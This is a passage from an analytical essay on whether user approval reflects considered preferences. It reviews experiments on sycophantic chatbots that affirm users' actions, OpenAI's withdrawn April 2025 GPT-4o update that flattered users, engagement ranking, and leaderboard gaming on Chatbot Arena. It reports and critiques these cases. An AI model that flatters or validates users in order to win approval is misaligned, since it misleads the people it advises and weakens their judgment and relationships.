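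Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method on questions nobody can verify, such as those about historical or legal disputes and artistic merit, but they tested it only on questions with known answers. The method could work on a moral question only if a judgment tends to be more common when it is correct, and if people have some sense of how opinion would differ if the judgment were incorrect.

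A view can also be more popular than people predict for reasons unrelated to insight. People may hide an opinion because they expect disapproval, so everyone underestimates how many share it. In an anonymous survey, that opinion will be surprisingly popular, and the method will select it as the best answer whether it is an objection to a cruel custom or a prejudice that people are ashamed to admit.

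To find out how often this happens, researchers would need moral questions with known answers. *AllotNet* (2026), which models how people allocate humanitarian aid, describes real preference data as having "no answer key". It instead simulates a population with chosen values and biases, then checks whether the model can recover them. A similar simulation could test whether the surprisingly popular method finds a moral answer that researchers chose in advance. But they would also have to decide how that answer influences people's votes, and nobody has been able to measure that influence for real moral questions.

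## Experiments on people who receive the answers they prefer

Researchers can't look up whether a person owes a relative an apology, but they can measure how an answer affects the person who receives it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave people either approval or criticism of how they had behaved in a conflict. Those who got approval rated the reply higher and trusted its source more, but were less willing to make peace with the other person.

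### How often models take the user's side

Most earlier research on sycophancy counted how often a model agrees with a false or doubtful claim. Cheng and colleagues studied a broader behavior, affirming the user's actions or self-image. A model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while disagreeing with what they said.

The researchers tested 11 language models on three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 sentences describing potentially harmful actions such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Of the replies that either endorsed or criticized what the user had done, they calculated the share that endorsed it. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

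That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, list the results for each model. On the requests for advice, the models' endorsement rates averaged 87 percent, more than twice the 39 percent rate for human replies (by columnists and top-voted Reddit users).

But these rates leave out most replies, which took no explicit side. Across all replies to the requests for advice, the endorsement rate calculated from the preprint's counts is about 25 percent for the models and 12 percent for people. The difference in open disapproval is larger, at 19 percent for people and about 3 percent for the models. The models' 47 percent endorsement rate for harmful actions likewise falls to about 10 percent when all replies are counted, and that test had no human comparison.

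On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases, against 0 percent for people. The human figure is 0 because the researchers used only posts whose top comment blamed the poster. Any disagreement with the forum therefore counts as siding with the poster, and a model that chose at random would score 50 percent. A fairer test would also measure how often models blame posters whom the forum cleared. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

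### Three experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either defended or blamed them. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as not inviting a sibling to a party, and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds.

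Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. They also rated the reply and its source. The table gives the estimated effect of a reply that defended the participant, compared with one that blamed them, in points on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
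|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The effects on people's judgment of themselves were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Willingness to repair fell by 0.49 points, or about 10 percent, which implies a drop from roughly 4.9 to 4.4, still above the middle of the scale. Behavior also differed somewhat. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had read a reply blaming them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read one defending them.

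People rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it, but this belief did not protect them from its influence. A warm tone did not change the effect on their judgment either, though it did affect trust. The table's figures for the first experiment are for machine-like replies, and according to the preprint's estimates, the 0.61-point advantage in trusted integrity vanished when both replies were warm. People may therefore hold bluntness against a critic more than the criticism itself. Tone can't be the whole explanation, though, because both models in the live chat had instructions to be polite and empathic, and people still preferred the one that defended them.

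### Approval compared with what?

The live experiment compared two extremes. Whatever the user had done, one model was instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had asked for conflicts in which either side might have a point. Some participants had presumably done little wrong, so they had good reason to prefer the first model and to see less need to apologize.

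The experiment also does not establish that approval made people less willing to repair a relationship, because participants gave their ratings only after the chat and no group talked to a neutral model. Blame may instead have made people more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologize are different outcomes, but this result is a reason to suspect that the blaming model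 produced part of the effect in *Science*.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic model, and they tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging model were more likely to cite objective advice. Choosing the sycophantic model need not be a mistake, because someone who wants to feel understood after a bad day may stand by that wish on reflection. But talking to it may still have a downside. In a three-week trial, people who talked to the sycophantic model ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

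However, more flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one AI model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy with it or get feedback on emails. People found the version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated the two flattering versions no higher than the model with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time on a separate test. Naveed and Fain describe a tension between accuracy and approval because the accuracy-first version also gave up far fewer correct answers under pressure (82 percent accuracy, against 60 percent with no special instructions). But they measured this on factual questions that the participants never saw, while the participants rated discussions of questions such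 as whether a four-day week should be standard. Their lower ratings therefore don't show that they disliked more accurate answers.

### What the preference shows about endorsement

These studies measure what people approve of and what happens to them next, but not what they endorse. Cheng and colleagues came close when they told participants, at the end of the live experiment, that the model's stance had been part of the experiment and was not a real judgment of their behavior. A second rating at that point would have shown whether people still trusted a model that would have defended almost anything they did, but the procedure did not include one.

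The preprint predicts that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy. Some participants praised the defending model as fair or free from bias. If they preferred it for that reason, their preference depended on a factual mistake, much as Lonnie's craving for milk did, and correcting the mistake might change it. It is unclear how many people this describes. In written comments, about 7 percent of those who talked to the defending model mentioned objectivity, as did about 8 percent of those who talked to the blaming one.

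Calling the preferred answers harmful also requires a view about who was in the wrong. For the imagined conflicts, that view came from the most upvoted comment on Reddit, which the preprint calls a proxy for ground truth. An upvote is a quick sign of approval, much like a preference label, so the study relies on one kind of popular judgment to criticize another. In one of the four posts, a mother scolds her sister for getting angry at a 16-year-old who wouldn't cook dinner. The top comment blamed the mother, but careful people could plausibly defend her.

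There are still reasons to trust the forum more than the poster on average, though it can be wrong about any particular mother. Rawls set aside the judgments of people who stand to gain from the answer, and Reddit's voters, unlike the poster, have nothing at stake. The voters have also heard only the poster's side, which probably makes the poster look better than a full account would, so a verdict against the poster carries more weight than one in the poster's favor.

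In a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also raised the question of whom to compare AI with. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal effect, and called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the letter's objections in a blog post, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng doubted that top-rated comments and expert replies capture how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too, and warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

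Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no comparison is perfect and that the right one depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict because many people regard AI as a neutral source. Their results also held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead of Reddit. They left open whether friends and family would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

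The reply defends the comparison well for people who come to AI for an outside opinion. But paid workers judging a stranger's story also make quick judgments, so the extra check shows that the verdicts are common without showing that they are correct. Meng's point about human flattery has a similar limit. If friends flatter as much as AI does, then AI's flattery is normal for a friend, but people might still be better off with less from both.

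### Rating the same conversation two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate the same answers twice. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. After a chatbot conversation on a topic such as homework, shopping or travel, the extension asked for ratings on five-point scales. If an email on the same topic with similar wording later appeared in the person's Gmail, the extension showed the old conversation and asked whether they would now rate it differently.

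The extension captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71, falling in 32 and rising in 8, with an average drop of 0.38 points. Trust was the only dimension with a statistically significant change (p = .045). Relevance ratings changed more often, in 54 conversations, but a third of those changes were increases.

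This is weak evidence of a general decline. The researchers report tests on five dimensions, and five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 23 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. The 71 conversations also came from only eight people, all regular chatbot users, and the other results suggest that a few of them did most of the revising. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would be very strong evidence if the conversations were independent, but the reported p-value is .068, the value the test gives when only four people change, all in the same direction.

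The study also had no comparison group that rated the conversations again without the delay or the email. Very high first ratings tend to fall the second time because they have little room to rise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts to reconsider may have made people more critical, and that they can't distinguish better judgment from hindsight.

The participants' reasons for changing their minds are more informative than the averages. One confidently repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, until one of them pointed out that the policy no longer applied. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine, but needed YouTube to understand it and was disappointed by the meal, though this conversation was not among those rated. The repeated questions also made that participant warier of the chatbot's tendency to affirm everything. Checking an answer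 could also raise its rating, as when a participant consulted several research papers and then gave an answer higher marks for accuracy and relevance.

Learning that a policy has been repealed is a good reason to trust an answer less, so the later rating is better by almost any account of considered judgment. The recipe case is similar because the cook learned how the meal turned out. But homework made up 69 percent of the captured conversations and relationship advice was rare, so the study provides little evidence on whether people come to regret receiving approval for how they treated a sibling.

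### Best overall, or best in the long run

Asking raters to think further ahead is easier than waiting two days. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counselors and personal trainers. Each participant read two posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, with four unlabeled replies to each: the top comment, another highly rated comment, and answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5. Participants ranked the replies from best to worst overall, then by how much the poster would benefit from following the advice for several months.

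Raters ranked the AI answers above the human comments both overall and on long-term benefit, with a wider margin on long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked about equally overall. GPT-4o ranked higher on long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters had judged GPT-4o slightly more inclined than GPT-5 to please the reader at the expense of objective guidance, so considering long-term benefit did not make them favor the less flattering model.

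In a second study, 49 raters compared four edited replies. A Reddit comment improved by an AI model ranked first overall, but a GPT-4o answer improved in the same way ranked first for long-term benefit. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the wording of the question changed the ranking. That is plausible, but they report no significance test for this reversal at the top.

The design would make a difference between the two rankings hard to interpret anyway. Everyone ranked the replies overall first and for the long term second, so the change could come from reading the replies again. The first question already asked which reply was most *effective*, which invites raters to think about results. The raters were also predicting what would help a stranger, with no information about what did help. Their second ranking may have been more thoughtful, but the study can't show that it was more accurate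 or that the person who wrote the post would agree with it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly varied how much people knew, or how long they had to think, before they judged the same answers. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) comes closest, since it varied how AI answers were delivered to the people voting on them. Users judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually. They did not judge answers detectably more favorably after a longer wait. Delivery can therefore affect votes, but the waiting result doesn't show the effect of more time to think, because users have nothing to reflect on before an answer arrives.

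The missing experiment could start from the live chats in *Science*, with a neutral reply added to the defending and blaming ones. Everyone would rate all three replies immediately. The researchers would then randomly assign people to four groups and have them rate the replies again after an unrelated task, after a day to think, after reading the other person's account of the conflict, or after both the day and the account. Ratings from the unrelated-task group would show how much ratings change just because people are asked twice. To get honest accounts from the other side, the researchers could recruit pairs of siblings or roommates who had quarreled.

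If 70 percent of people who had done only the unrelated task still preferred the defending reply, a study with about 350 people per group, or about 1,400 in all, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 60 percent in another group. That is fewer people than the 2,405 in the *Science* experiments.

If reading the other person's account changed people's preferences but a day's thought did not, they had lacked relevant facts when they gave their original ratings, and developers could improve the ratings by informing raters. If a day's thought alone changed their preferences, the original ratings partly recorded a passing mood. If most people still preferred the reply that defended them, even after reading the account and thinking for a day, it would be much harder to argue that their ratings had misrepresented what they endorse, though they could still be wrong about who owed whom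 an apology.

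## Deployed systems trained or ranked on user approval

Companies have trained products on users' reactions at a far larger scale than any experiment on flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. Social media companies have ranked posts by users' reactions for much longer, and public leaderboards rank chatbots by users' votes. Such cases can show that what people reward in real products, as in experiments, differs from what they would endorse or from what is correct. They rarely show why, because companies change many things at once and publish little.

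### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

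OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless separately can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, and each of two new signals scores it 2 points above. If only one new signal is added, with 20 percent of the total weight, the flattering reply still scores lower, by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. If both are added, with 20 percent each, it scores higher, by $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$, and optimization can turn that small lead into a large change in behavior. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts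 don't include the weights. They are consistent with OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied on side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new training signal also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test was unlikely to expose a flaw in that signal.

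A *New York Times* investigation, which the Khaleej Times ran as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but according to a summary of the investigation by The Decoder, a technology news site, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too sycophantic.

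### An early assessment of the cause

OpenAI is a good source on what it changed, which tests it ran and why it went ahead with the release, but its explanation of the model's behavior is less certain. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said without qualification that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, published later the same week, gave an "early assessment" that user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher training data may each have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

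The incident is good evidence that users can approve of model behavior that the developer soon rejects, but weak evidence that the thumbs data alone produced that behavior. Neither account reports retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have helped separate the causes. The incident also doesn't establish what the users in the A/B test would have endorsed, because OpenAI judged the model by its own standards and neither account describes following up with the users who had liked it.

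OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, rely more on testers' impressions and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

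Training against a sycophancy score should improve results on a similar test, so the first comparison is less impressive than it looks. The figures from real conversations are more convincing, but OpenAI gave only the relative reductions. After a 69 percent drop, sycophancy could still be common or very rare, depending on the starting rate.

OpenAI kept using user reactions. The system card describes a router that picks a model for each question and learns partly from which responses people prefer. The *Wall Street Journal*, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these signals had not improved much on internal tests of science or reasoning. People may have liked the model for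 good reasons that such tests don't cover, but their preference was not evidence that it was more often right.

### What people click and what they say they want

Researchers have measured a similar gap on social media, where companies commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time. In an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged each tweet, in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

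Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore predicted what people said they wanted tolerably well in general, but badly for political tweets.

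Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. In a larger pool, people might have found civil opponents they wanted to read. People also answered quickly about a long series of tweets, so their answers are closer to another kind of rating than to considered judgments. Someone who says they want fewer tweets from their opponents might prefer to hear from them after thinking about it.

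Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform can misread engagement even if it cares only about its users' welfare. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. After each post there is a probability $q$ that the thoughtful side wants more. Once it has had enough it gains nothing further, but each post has a probability $p$ of hooking the impulsive side, which moves on to the next post regardless. In the basic version, the average number of posts viewed, $L$, and the average net value of a session, $U$, work out as

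$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $v$ is the average value of a post the thoughtful side wants, and the time spent on any post would have been worth 1 elsewhere.

Suppose $v = 2$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$. The user views 6 posts on average and gains 4. If the platform switches to more gripping posts and $p$ rises to 0.8, the user views 9 posts and gains only 1. If it instead finds posts that stay worthwhile for longer and $q$ rises to 0.9, the user views 11 and gains 9. Sessions get longer either way, so the platform can't tell from their length alone whether it has helped. If $p$ rises to 0.9 while $q$ stays at 0.8, a visit leaves the user worse off, and a user who foresees this stops coming.

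In the model, the thoughtful side's preferences count as the person's real ones, an assumption that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would dispute. The model also shows only that engagement can mislead, not how often it does.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits look like a better measure under the model, because a person's thoughtful side decides whether to visit at all, which makes returning a more considered choice than viewing one more post. But this reasoning depends on people knowing what a visit is worth to them. Someone who believes a chatbot's flattery will overestimate that value, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had done well on daily returns.

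### Ranking chatbots by votes

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project and is now called Arena, lets anyone enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In August 2024 its operators set out to explain why a small model, GPT-4o-mini, ranked so high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

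$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favor length. Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives $z = 0.33$, while comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 0.02. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

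Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may also remove some real quality, since an answer that explains its reasoning is longer and often better. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. By October 2026 the style-corrected ranking was Arena's default for text, according to the *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores.

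In April 2025 the leaderboard Arena announced that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly released version to the site. Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard.

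For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also simulated the effect of testing many variants, but the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, as Arena was then called, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes against an otherwise equal model, and a lead of 11 means winning about 52 percent. LMArena also said that the two copies' scores differed by no more than chance would predict, that any developer could test variants, and that new votes after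 release would remove the advantage.

New votes remove luck but not the advantage a variant gets from being longer or more flattering, because new voters are likely to favor the same things. Arena's operators see no problem in optimizing for voters. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models serve "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues worried that developers were learning to win votes on one site instead of improving their models. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on an automated test resembling Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judge, not people, had scored that test.

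Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives both sides some of what they wanted. It still allows several private variants and doesn't require developers to publish every score, though Singh and colleagues had asked for that requirement. But Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes come in, and lists the models it has retired. If a developer offers a model early on Arena, the version it later releases must be identical.

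### The same words, a different vote

In the French government's chatbot arena, compar:IA, votes changed even when the text of the answers stayed the same. When someone entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random whether to reuse that model's stored answer to save money. Stored answers were supposed to appear gradually, like new ones, but a bug made most of them appear almost instantly.

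*Worth the Wait?*, the November 2026 study that used this accident, reports that in conversations where only one answer was eligible for reuse, that answer won 20.6 percent of votes that were not ties when replayed and 51.7 percent when fresh. These figures combine different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, a replay lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. By comparison, doubling an answer's length raised its chance of winning by about 10 points.

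For 265 stored texts, there were decisive votes both when the text appeared gradually and when it was replayed faster. The same words won 57 percent of the time when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when replayed. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed text superficial or incorrect. Appearing faster can't make an answer less correct, so the votes reflected something other than correctness, regardless of which answer was right.

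The random draw makes this unusually strong causal evidence from the field, though it doesn't show whether voters gave credit for visible effort or found gradual text easier to read. Many of the prompts were short, and one accounted for 19 percent of the eligible answers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that already corrects for loading time. That correction makes sense if the ranking is meant to measure text quality, but someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use might reasonably want the experience of using it to count.

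### Why companies keep listening to users

After the rollback, OpenAI still defended user feedback, writing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong and that real-world use reveals problems its own tests miss. The incident supports this, because OpenAI identified the problem during two days of monitoring that included user feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, far more varied than any team of testers, and OpenAI admitted it had not fully recognized how many of them sought deeply personal advice.

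This is a strong argument for using feedback to find failures, especially ones users can see, such as a program that doesn't run or an ignored instruction. It is a weaker argument for training a model to maximize approval, because people rarely complain about flattery they enjoy. Experts can notice such failures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced ChatGPT's inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent.

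Experts can also miss what users value. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and immediately withdrew GPT-4o, users protested so strongly that the newsletter Platformer called the week tumultuous for the company. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it took users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone. In February 2026, a small group was still begging the company to keep GPT-4o. A preference that people hold for months and defend in public is better evidence of endorsement than a thumbs-up, even if long use of GPT-4o helped form it.

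## Methods for collecting considered judgments, and how they have performed

A developer can't wait months to learn which preferences users would defend, so researchers have tried to collect considered judgments directly, usually in about 15 minutes per person. Some methods use an AI model to question individuals about their reasons, some help a group write a statement its members can accept, and some ask people which values and principles an AI system should follow. These methods collect fewer answers than ordinary rating does, so they are worth using only if the extra thought improves the answers.

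### Questioning one person at a time

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that turns a conversation into a reward model for a single person. In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo defined respectful behavior for a character in a simple computer simulation. Four characters each own an orchard, and the main one wanders around collecting apples and garbage. The procedure had four steps:

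1. The system sorts recorded episodes into groups and shows the participant a typical one from each. The participant explains in one to three sentences whether the character behaved respectfully.
2. A language model guesses which features matter to the participant, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether it steals apples or picks up garbage. The participant responds, and can go back and reassess the first episodes.
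3. The system asks about the episode it is least sure of.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new episodes. This model is the participant's reward model.

In the third step, the system measures its uncertainty about an episode $\tau$ as

$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02.

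Participants then labeled 50 more episodes, 20 of which were used to test the reward models. The models were 68 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflection step and 50 percent for guessing. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when an accident is unavoidable, and accuracy was 65 percent with the reflection step and 53 percent without it. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) reports the same 30 participants and the same results, so it is not independent evidence.

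Reflection may have changed what participants thought, or only helped them express it. The reward model also had more text to work with. According to the 2024 paper, the version without reflection used only what participants had said before the second step, but everyone labeled the test episodes after the whole conversation. If the suggestions changed someone's idea of respect, their earlier statements would predict their later labels badly, even if those statements had described their earlier view perfectly. To separate these explanations, researchers would also need labels from before the conversation and a comparison group that spent the same time explaining more episodes without hearing suggestions.

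In interviews, five participants in the first study said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant, which is some evidence that their views changed. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, but the AI may also have steered the participants. Someone who had thought only about trespassing might start to care about garbage because the system mentioned it. In the case of the brother's debt, one interviewer could ask what the brother might say in his defense, and another how often he had let the writer down. Both questions encourage reflection, but they could lead to different reward models.

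Edelman and colleagues warn that an AI system can mistake its own suggestions for a user's values once the user has accepted them. Researchers could test for this by giving randomly chosen participants different suggestions and checking whether their final definitions follow those suggestions. However, participants can reject a suggestion, as at least one did, and they can read and correct the conversation more easily than a long list of labels.

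Simple labels sometimes worked better than the conversation. In the driving study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for the conversation. At the participants' average pace, 30 labels took about 7 minutes, while the conversation took 18. For respect, the conversation reached 68 percent and 30 labels reached 59 percent, but the conversation took about twice as long. Blair and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when people disagree and each has provided little data. Participants did disagree about respect. They used 12 different features to judge it, and only one pair used the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance.

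### Changing preferences through discussion

Separate interviews leave disagreements between people in place. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the political theorist Jon Elster described a view of politics on which people should try to resolve these disagreements through public debate before they vote. Markets take people's preferences as given, but in a public debate people have to offer reasons that others could accept, and they may change their preferences as a result. On this view, a vote held before the debate counts the wrong preferences because people have not yet had the chance to reconsider them.

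The political scientist James Fishkin put a version of this idea into practice with deliberative polls. A random sample of the public answers a survey, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and answers again. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains that the result represents what the public *would* think if it had a better opportunity to consider the question. This resembles the philosophers' idealized preferences, except that real people do the considering. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes using people's deliberate judgments as the target for powerful AI systems, but does not settle how to combine the judgments of people who still disagree.

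Discussion can move people's opinions closer together or further apart. In a 2005 experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed topics such as climate change with others from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 US voters from all parties for a long weekend of moderated discussion with briefing materials, and the parties moved closer on many of the issues that had divided them most. The mix of people in the groups, the moderators and the briefing materials probably explain much of the difference.

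Agreement can also come from conformity. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on judging the length of lines, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer roughly a third of the time. Elster wrote that he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous.

### An AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had groups of about five people exchange opinions through an AI mediator rather than face to face, on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

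Each member first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The mediator used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The mediator then produced revised statements, and the members voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

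The mediator thus depends on preference learning. Its reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings and predicts which statement people will endorse shortly after reading it. If people tend to endorse comfortable or vague statements, the mediator will tend to select such statements.

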